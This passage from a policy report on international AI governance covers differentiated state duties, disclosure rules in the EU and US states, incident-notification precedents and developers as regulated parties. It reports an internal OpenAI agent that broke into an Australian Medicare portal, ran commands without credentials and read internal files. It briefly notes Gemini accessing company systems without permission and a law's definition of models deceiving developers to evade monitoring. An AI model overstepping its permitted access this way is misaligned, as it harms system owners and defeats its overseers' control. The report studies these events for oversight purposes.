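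After about three years at the threefold rate, or less than two at the sixfold rate, a training run the size of the UAE's Falcon run of 2023 would be enough for the hypothetical cyberattack model. The UAE would then host a model with the same dangerous capability that had brought the United States and China into the group with heavier duties, but a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover it.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross 10²⁶ with models that are no longer near the frontier. The threshold should rise as the most advanced developers' training runs grow if the aim is to cover only those developers, but it should fall if the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability. Lowering it would gradually extend the heavier duties to more countries, and the agreement might end up like the Montreal Protocol, with the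 same limits for everyone.

Training compute is also a poor guide to capability when developers improve a model after training, for instance by letting it work longer on each problem. Stauffacher adds that capable models increasingly run on local devices, outside the large data centres that regulators can easily find. He proposes that the UN's scientific panel review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule.

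### What the proposals would divide

The proposal closest to a climate-style division comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. The programme's report calls for responsibilities that vary with each country's "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation", and cites the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries as precedents. Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other Chinese companies.

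This formula combines income, present development and regulatory capacity but does not weight them. China has high technological capacity but a middling income, so the formula does not determine how heavy its duties would be. The report also says that "technologically leading developers" should be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. That term seems to mean companies rather than states, and the recommendation does not specify what their governments would owe other governments.

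Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend sharing information about the capabilities of advanced models and about safety incidents, mandatory transparency for companies, and regular reports from countries on how they have met their responsibilities. But they do not say that countries with frontier developers should disclose more than others. They mainly object that, under the present arrangements, developing countries bear heavy compliance costs and have little influence over the rules.

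Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made the most explicit call for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) ahead of the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). In May, the Forum had asked for the principle to become a "ground norm for international AI governance".

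The coalitions mainly want assistance. In their joint statement (published in full by the African digital policy organisation CIPESA, 2026), the section on common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) sets out their argument that rules on trade, tax and intellectual property transfer wealth from South to North. They propose a global commitment to pay for AI infrastructure and models in the South. The section includes no request for frontier states to report on training runs or test results.

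In its submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum calls for mandatory risk assessments before the release of high-risk systems, audits afterwards, and binding standards in place of voluntary commitments. However, it presents these as general requirements and does not link them to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. A government could therefore support the coalitions' version of the principle by paying into a fund, without disclosing anything about its own developers.

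The joint statement is also unclear about which countries would pay. Lean describes the proposed division as one between developed and developing countries, which would put China among the recipients. But the statement blames "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" for dominating the technology. If control of AI is the reason for heavier responsibilities, China should also pay.

Stauffacher's paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation instead proposes the same binding duties for every state. He writes that "safety rules should follow what systems can do, not who built them". Kenya would have the same duty as the United States but would not have to do anything under it until a Kenyan developer built a system above his threshold. Similarly, most countries have duties concerning nuclear power stations even though they have no such stations.

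His model is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments left most banking rules to individual countries but agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. Regulators identify these banks by their size, their complexity, their links to other institutions and how easily others could replace them. They update the list every year, so a bank can join or leave it without a treaty amendment.

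The US Senate objected to the Kyoto approach because it set binding emissions limits for developed countries but not for developing ones such as China. Identical AI duties would avoid this objection, since a Chinese model would trigger the same duties as an American one. China could also keep its developing-country status.

Stauffacher's capability test, performance "well beyond the prior state of the art", would need revision. Taken literally, it would cover the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but not a competitor that matched it a year later, because the competitor would only have equalled the state of the art. A list of specific dangerous capabilities would cover both. Identical duties also do not redistribute the cost of regulation, so his proposal pairs them with commitments on access.

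### What the Group of 77 and China want

The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries including India, Kenya and the UAE, usually speaks at the UN together with China. At a preparatory meeting in New York in May 2026, it complained that a small number of countries and companies, "mainly from the North", controlled AI's data, infrastructure and computing power (Group of 77, 2026). It said that voluntary approaches alone were not enough to deal with systemic risks, and that rules should suit countries' different circumstances and capacities.

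In Geneva in July, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for technology transfer, new sources of voluntary finance, freedom to set national policy and lasting support for institutions. It accepted that transparency and human oversight are important, but said they must come with practical support so that all countries can apply them. This resembles Article 4(7) of the climate convention, which makes developing countries' performance depend on the help they receive.

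Neither statement mentions CBDR or proposes that frontier states disclose more. Applying the principle to AI might divide the group. A test based on present AI development would separate China from the other members, and a test based on income would separate the UAE from Kenya. A common demand for finance and technology avoids both divisions. The risk of division may explain both omissions, although the group has not said so.

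Other organisations of developing countries have similar priorities. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls governance "a shared responsibility of the entire international community" and asks for a global AI fund, mandatory technology transfer and room for national policy. It also wants developing countries to be able to test and evaluate AI systems, which would at least let them use information that frontier states disclosed. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests an AI centre modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which also borrows the climate system's assistance rather than its reporting duties.

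According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting saw emerging agreement that gaps in computing power, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop and govern AI. Governments have barely begun to negotiate who must do more about these gaps, which is harder to agree on than the gaps themselves.

China presents itself as a provider of help. In *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that Jia, the country's ambassador in Geneva, called China a "pioneer in AI capacity building" and said countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides. The ministry's summary does not mention developing-country status or claim lighter duties for China.

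China has shown that it can keep its developing-country status without claiming every benefit. In September 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, said that China would not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, although it still calls itself a developing country there. The organisation's rules give developing countries longer deadlines and other concessions, and members can largely decide for themselves whether they qualify. A similar position on AI would let China accept the duties of a frontier state without changing its place in the climate treaties.

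### The opposite division in the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 puts stricter inspection duties on states without nuclear weapons. It recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and Article III requires all other parties to accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities. These parties declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the records, measure the material and use seals and cameras to detect diversion to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty under the treaty, although each has voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to inspection.

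Among the six countries in the earlier table, the United States, China and France therefore have the lightest inspection duties, while the UAE and Kenya must accept full safeguards. India never joined the treaty, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

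The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, which makes sense if the main danger is that more countries will build bombs. In return, those states received promises that included help with peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. An AI treaty with the same division would let the United States and China say little about their own frontier models while inspectors monitored data centres in the UAE and India. It would miss most of the present risk, which comes from models that American and Chinese companies have already built.

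American export policy has already divided countries by how far Washington trusts them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world into three groups for the purchase of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close partners, including France, faced few restrictions; a middle group, including India, Kenya and the UAE, faced limits; and a third group, including China, could buy almost none. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with its main requirements. Other governments would be unlikely to accept Washington's trust as the basis of a treaty.

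The nuclear approach would become more relevant if dangerous capabilities spread to more states as training gets cheaper, but nuclear safeguards depend on accounting for physical material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a state that wants that much must produce it or obtain it from someone who has. A state can acquire an AI model by downloading a copy, so inspecting the data centres of states new to the technology would not reliably show which models they had.

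## What would each group of states have to disclose?

An AI agreement would depend mainly on disclosure because inspections are of limited use. The European Union and California already require developers to report on frontier models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Few of these reports reach other governments. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government health portal. OpenAI told the Australian government 83 days later, according to official emails summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

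### Six kinds of information

The table lists what governments could disclose, with one plausible recipient and timetable for each item.

| Information | Purpose | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Warn that a more capable model is coming | International secretariat | Within two weeks of the decision to start |
| Capability and safety test results | Let other countries prepare defences | Safety institutes in detail, all parties in summary | Before release |
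| Developers' risk frameworks | Show what developers have promised to do about dangerous capabilities | Public | On adoption and after each change |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Reveal risks that arise before release | The developer's government, with a summary to the secretariat | Every three months |
| Serious incidents | Let affected countries limit the damage | Affected states, then the secretariat | Within a day or two of discovery |
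| The state's own oversight | Show how far to trust its other reports | Public | Every one or two years |

A notice of a training run could be short. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. They give the date, launch area and impact area, but no details of the missile's design. A training notice could similarly name the developer, the expected compute and the likely end date without explaining how the model works. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed a similar duty on American developers, requiring them to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the voluntary framework of June 2026 did not restore the duty.

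Test results would be more useful to other governments but also more sensitive. If tests show that a new model can find unknown flaws in hospital software, Peru's health ministry would want a few weeks to install fixes before the public can use the model. But the detailed results would also show attackers what to use the model for. Most governments could receive a warning and advice on defence, while a few safety institutes receive the detailed results.

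A risk framework sets out which capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. Several leading developers already publish theirs, so a duty to disclose them would add little work and little new information. Prompt notice of changes would be the most valuable part of the duty, because a developer can relax its own framework.

Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The agent in the Australian case was an internal model that lacked the protections public models usually have. A disclosure agreement that covered only released models would miss such systems.

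Reports on a state's own oversight help other governments judge what it means when that state reports no incidents. Suppose two frontier states each report no serious incidents in a year. One has a law requiring developers to report incidents and 50 staff who check that they do, while the other relies on developers to volunteer the information. The first state's report is much better evidence of safety.

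### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of training runs. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that a model will reach it. The duty applies to models for the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

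Article 55(1) adds four duties for developers of these models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises them as evaluating the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act also binds developers that do not sign.

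The code's main disclosure document is a model report, which signatories give to the Commission's AI Office before placing a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model, the developer's assessment of systemic risks and the measures taken to reduce them. Under the existing rules, this is the fullest account of a frontier model that a public authority regularly receives.

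Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code allows 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers don't need proof that a model disrupted critical infrastructure before they report it, because ALLAI notes that reasonable suspicion is enough. The duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission published a standard reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting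 template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Other governments could adopt the form so that developers don't have to describe the same incident in several formats.

### What three American states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a risk framework, review it every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

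Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

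- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

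If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definitions of a reportable incident are narrow, so an agent that copied confidential files from a foreign ministry would not trigger a report unless it also deceived its developer or caused physical harm or enormous losses.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but shortens the general deadline to 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes this as a marked departure from California's law. California also starts the clock when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. In New York, the clock can start as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably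 believe that an incident occurred.

Illinois also chose 72 hours from reasonable belief in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act is the first American state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they have followed the law and their own risk frameworks. They must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

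None of the three laws requires notice of a training run. But New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement naming the company, its offices and its main owners. In New York, the statement must also name three contact people. These statements will create a basic register of frontier developers, which an international agreement would also need.

### The G7's voluntary reports

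The G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire in which companies can explain how they follow the code. Its subjects include risk assessment, security, transparency, internal governance and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

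The answers describe a company's general practices, so they don't include test results for a particular model or notice of a particular incident. Companies take part voluntarily, but any government can read the reports, including governments outside the G7 and the OECD.

### Which reports reach other governments

| Rules | Binding? | Main recipients | Deadline for incidents | Access for other governments |
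|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Act is; the code is voluntary | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No general duty to inform governments outside the EU |
| California | Yes | Emergency office; public for frameworks and release reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The law names only state and federal bodies |
| New York | From January 2027 | Office in the financial regulator; public | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Possible, at the office's discretion |
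| Illinois | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Emergency agency and attorney general; public | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | The law names only state and federal bodies |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | No | Public, through the OECD | None | Any government can read the reports |

The EU already receives information about foreign models without a treaty. An American company that signs the code sends its model report directly to Brussels, without needing the American government's approval. Companies accept this because they want to sell in Europe. Australia might be able to impose a similar condition, but Kenya's market is much smaller, and a developer might not offer its newest model there. A treaty would most help countries that cannot obtain the information by threatening to restrict sales.

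Confidential reports in the United States mostly stay within the country. California allows officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and Illinois uses nearly the same list. New York allows the office to share reports with "other governmental entities", a term it does not define. This might include a foreign government, but the office has no duty to contact one. California's rule on imminent danger could also cover a foreign police force, since it refers to any "appropriate" authority.

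Starting in January 2027, California will publish an annual summary of incidents, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The summaries will combine incidents and remove names. They might help a foreign government understand trends, but they will come too late for it to protect a computer system.

China requires companies to submit security assessments and file details of their algorithms with its internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules are mainly about content and influence over public opinion, and they create no duty to inform other governments. Officials in the two leading frontier countries, China and the United States, therefore hold some relevant information, at least at state level in the American case, but the two countries have no general arrangement for exchanging it.

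The American laws offer a way to avoid duplicate reports. Each lets officials accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own. New York then requires the developer to send it a copy of any incident report when it files the report federally. An AI agreement could use the same method, with one report going to the developer's government and every affected state.

### The 24-hour notice for disease outbreaks

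The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their current form in 2005, bind almost every country. National authorities should assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours. If an event may be an emergency of international concern, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

Officials decide whether to notify by answering four questions:

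- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify. A severe but familiar outbreak in one remote district might not qualify, while a small cluster of an unknown disease near an international airport probably would. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, governments must report even a single case.

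The Regulations also apply to evidence of risks outside a country's territory. A government that finds an infected traveller arriving from abroad may have to tell WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also ask a government to verify press reports or other unofficial information, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It received the information on 3 January, and China faced no penalty for the delay.

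Every party has the same duty to notify, but the Regulations gave governments five years, with possible extensions, to build the necessary laboratories and surveillance. This is an example of Rajamani's differentiated implementation.

### The nuclear Early Notification Convention

A nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactive material. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may cause a radioactive release that matters for safety in another country, the convention requires the responsible state to notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

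The Convention covers accidents at facilities that belong to a party or to "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so a government has to report an accident at a private company's reactor. The same wording in an AI treaty would require the United States to report an incident caused by OpenAI's systems.

As under the health rules, every party has the same duty to notify, whether or not it has a nuclear power station. For incident reports, these precedents support Stauffacher's principle of identical duties rather than separate lists of developed and developing countries.

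The Convention sets no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened decides whether it affects other states. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government gave notice of one. An AI agent that enters a foreign computer system may be harder to detect than the ruthenium was, because it may leave only a few lines in an access log that look much like any other visitor's.

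### An illustrative schedule

The table combines these precedents with the existing AI rules to illustrate how an agreement could divide disclosure duties. No government has proposed this schedule, and negotiators could reasonably choose other thresholds and deadlines.

| Duty | All states | States hosting large deployments | Frontier states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff an emergency contact point day and night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
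| Notify affected states of serious AI incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report on national AI oversight | Every two years | Every two years | Every year |
| List large data centres that run frontier models | No | Every year | Every year |
| Report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | Within two weeks of the decision to start |
| Share summaries of capability and safety tests | No | No | Before release |
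| Make developers publish risk frameworks | No | No | On adoption, with changes within 30 days |
| Summarise internal use of unreleased models | No | No | Every three months |

A state would host a large deployment if data centres on its territory used, say, more than 100 megawatts to run frontier models. That is enough power for roughly 70,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, including cooling and other equipment. The UAE might qualify, since OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced plans in 2025 for a much larger campus there. These states need extra duties because data centre operators have records of what happens in their facilities, and the host government may be able to make them preserve those records. But the government would not have to report test results that only a foreign developer holds.

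Kenya would have the common duties, and the United States and China would have all the duties in the table. States would move between groups automatically when they crossed a threshold. France, for example, would move into the frontier group if a French developer started a large enough training run.

The three common duties could start at different times. A government can name a contact point almost immediately, because this requires little more than a telephone, an email address and people on shift. States with few specialists could have three extra years to publish their first oversight report. The duty to report known incidents should start at once, since even a short, incomplete warning may help another country.

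Frontier states would have to do most of the reporting, but there probably wouldn't be much of it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and fewer would have exceeded the schedule's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The schedule would require a developer, within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that a serious incident had occurred, to tell its own government and the contact point of every state it knew to be affected. Its government would then have another 24 hours to confirm the notice, which could still list the cause as unknown. Because the developer would notify affected states directly, a slow or unwilling home government could not hold up the warning.

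### What happened at Medicare

An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending first tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When this failed, it turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, then read internal program files and settings and created a small test file.

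OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a broader network compromise, but criticised the company for its delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Three other Australian systems may also have been affected (Mynavi News, *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス*, 2026).

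The table uses Australian time. Many accounts date the breach to 18 June, because it was still that day in the United States. Counting from the American date to the Australian date of the notice gives 84 days, which is one too many.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
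| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister but does not mention the breach | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the incident | 92 |
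| 24 September | Albanese's public announcement reaches Australia | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff read it about 35 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office received its first notice nine days after the email, and OpenAI was not responsible for most of that delay. A contact point staffed day and night could have helped if its staff knew they had to alert ministers quickly.

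Services Australia was still working to fix the vulnerability on 14 September, 87 days after the agent found it. The agent seems to have done little damage, but the delay mattered because someone else might have found the same weakness and used it for something worse.

### Who would have owed notice, and when

Existing rules would probably not have required a report. The California law was in force, but the available evidence shows no death, injury or loss near $1 billion. The agent got around the Australian portal's restrictions, which is different from deceiving OpenAI to escape its monitoring. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and they define incidents the same way.

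It is less clear whether the EU's rules applied. The incident might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the AI Act applies to models on the European market, and this agent was internal and the known harm was in Australia. Even if the rules did apply, OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office, which has no general duty to tell the Australian government.

The deadlines below run from 12 August, but the correct start date could be earlier because OpenAI may have had good reason to suspect a breach before its security team recorded one.

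| Rules | Would the incident have qualified? | Latest date for notice if it had | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | 27 August | State emergency office |
| New York and Illinois, had they been in force | Probably not | 15 August | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | Unclear | 17 August | AI Office |
| Illustrative schedule | Yes | 13 August | Australia's contact point and the US government |

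Under the illustrative schedule, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia and the US government by 13 August, four weeks before its actual email. The United States would have had to confirm the notice to Australia by 14 August. Australia could then have complained to the US government about any delay, whereas in September it could only complain to OpenAI.

The schedule would catch the Medicare breach only if it defined a serious incident broadly enough. Negotiators could adapt the four health questions:

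- Did the system cause serious harm?
- Was its behaviour unusual or unexpected?
- Did it affect another country?
- Could the same thing happen elsewhere?

As with disease outbreaks, notice would be required if the answer to any two questions was yes. The harm at Medicare seems to have been limited, but the answer to every other question is yes. A developer would therefore have had to report the breach without first proving that anyone was hurt.

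This test could also produce too many reports. Agents often try another route when a web page is blocked, and a warning about every such attempt would bury the useful ones. The agreement could set a minimum threshold for reporting, such as reading non-public data or changing a file without permission. The Medicare agent did both. Systems from other companies might also meet the threshold. Mynavi News reports that Google acknowledged in September that Gemini had accessed three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May.

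A faster deadline would still have left most of the delay, because 54 of the 83 days before OpenAI's email passed before the date by which it had recorded the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery can even reward a developer for not looking for breaches. The schedule could require developers to search internal agents' records for signs of unauthorised access within 30 days of each run. Australia would then have heard about the breach by about 20 July, if the search had found it.

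Such searches would be difficult. OpenAI found the incident during a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". People cannot read that many records, so developers would have to rely largely on automated searches, which can miss things. Australia's systems had failed to detect the intrusion, and the agency learned of it only from OpenAI's email.

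## How do firms with proprietary capabilities differ from states as regulated parties?

Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI because the company had the records. An AI treaty would bind the United States, but OpenAI would not be a party to it. Frontier developers have proprietary capabilities, meaning they own their most capable systems and can keep the details secret. They differ from states as regulated parties in at least five ways.

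| | State | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Standing under treaties | Joins by consent and answers to the other parties | Usually has duties only through national law |
| Information | Knows what it collects or can compel | Holds the model, the logs and the test results |
| Ability to move | Has a fixed territory, but can leave the treaty | Can relocate, merge or create subsidiaries |
| Grounds for refusing disclosure | National security, or never having agreed | Constitutional rights and trade secrets |
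| Penalties that hurt | Lost trade, funding or access to other states' information | Fines, lost sales and lawsuits |

### Information that only the developer has

A government can estimate its country's carbon emissions largely from fuel sales, without questioning every polluter, but it has no equivalent measure for AI capabilities. Electricity use might show that a data centre is busy, but not whether the model inside can help someone make a virus. Finding that out requires testing the model, and the developer decides who gets access to it.

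*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safety tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, monitoring for illicit use and giving governments models to test before release. Ball argues that the law should therefore regulate the company instead of the model. Developers update their models almost weekly, and many rules based on training compute missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Rules for the company would also cover internal models, such as the agent in the Medicare case.

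A company-based rule needs a way to select the companies. California's $500 million revenue threshold counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid it by splitting up. But a well-funded laboratory could build a frontier model before it had much revenue. An agreement could use a compute threshold to identify frontier developers and apply the duties to each developer's whole corporate group.

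### Moving and restructuring

Companies can change their nationality or owner quickly. In 2025 Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, Chinese officials announced a review of the deal, so a company's former home state may still claim some authority over it. Elon Musk's xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. A treaty that listed developers by name would have needed two updates for xAI within a year.

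Frontier developers are harder to relocate than start-ups because they need enormous amounts of electricity and advanced chips, and the United States restricts exports of those chips. But the company that legally owns a model need not be in the same country as the computers or the staff. A Californian developer could transfer a model to a foreign subsidiary while the same engineers kept working on it in San Francisco.

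Canada avoided the Kyoto Protocol's penalties by withdrawing from the treaty. An AI developer could avoid national rules without any state withdrawing, by moving to a country outside the agreement. Its former home state would remain a party but would no longer have the developer's work to report.

### American limits on compelled disclosure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies' speech, including their right not to speak. Courts more readily uphold laws that make a company disclose uncontroversial facts about its products than laws that make it express a view. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule requiring manufacturers to say if their products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court objected that the rule made companies describe their own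 products as ethically tainted.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California are closer to AI. In one, the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. In the other, it blocked a requirement for online services to assess how they might expose children to harmful material. The law did not require companies to publish these assessments, only to give them to state officials on request, so confidentiality alone may not protect a disclosure law in court.

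These cases suggest some AI disclosures are legally safer than others. A notice that a developer will use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finish in March contains only facts, but a report on whether a model could cause a catastrophe requires judgement, and a developer could argue that the government is forcing it to criticise its own product. The government could reply that it has long required safety assessments for drugs and chemicals, and that a model's ability to help make a weapon is a product hazard, unlike the content of social media posts.

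Courts have begun to hear AI developers' constitutional challenges to regulation. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. It claimed that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. No court seems to have ruled on whether SB 53, California's frontier AI law, violates the First Amendment.

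In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge US state AI laws. The same order told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

A treaty would not remove the constitutional obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. American negotiators would therefore have reason to prefer factual reports. Companies also have some protection in Europe, where the EU's highest court has held in competition cases that the European Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot make a company admit that it broke the law.

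### When a company's act counts as the state's

A state is not automatically responsible for what its companies do. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but according to the International Court of Justice many of them reflect customary law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them without a treaty. Three of the articles describe when a company's act counts as the state's own:

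- **Article 5** applies when national law gives a company governmental authority and the company is using it. An example would be a developer whose system decides visa applications on the government's behalf.
- **Article 8** applies when a company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An example would be an intelligence agency telling a developer to send an agent into a foreign ministry's network.
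- **Article 11** applies when a state acknowledges and adopts conduct as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, which made Iran responsible for it.

Article 8 is hard to satisfy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for all their abuses. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses were committed. By the same reasoning, a government's contracts with a developer, or its shares in one, would not make it responsible for everything the developer's systems did.

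None of the three articles seems to fit the Medicare breach. Nothing made public suggests that the US government authorised, ordered or later approved the agent's intrusion. If the United States was responsible at all, it was for its own failure to supervise OpenAI.

### What the Court said about private emitters

Some governments told the International Court of Justice in the 2025 climate case that they could not be responsible for private companies' emissions. The Court replied that it did not need to attribute the emissions to the state, because a state must regulate private emitters with due diligence and is responsible for its own failure to do so.

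The Court said that due diligence requires a state to have legislation, administrative procedures, a means of enforcement and enough vigilance to make the system work. The more likely and serious the harm, the more the state must do. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the Court read a similar duty into Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement, so the domestic measures the article requires must extend to private actors. Foster, in the University of Auckland commentary, finds that the Court gave relatively little attention to private actors overall, but sees an advantage in this because it keeps the focus on governments.

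The customary duty to prevent environmental harm also binds states outside the climate treaties, so the United States still has this duty after leaving the Paris Agreement. If customary law contained a similar duty for AI, a frontier state could not escape it by refusing to sign a treaty.

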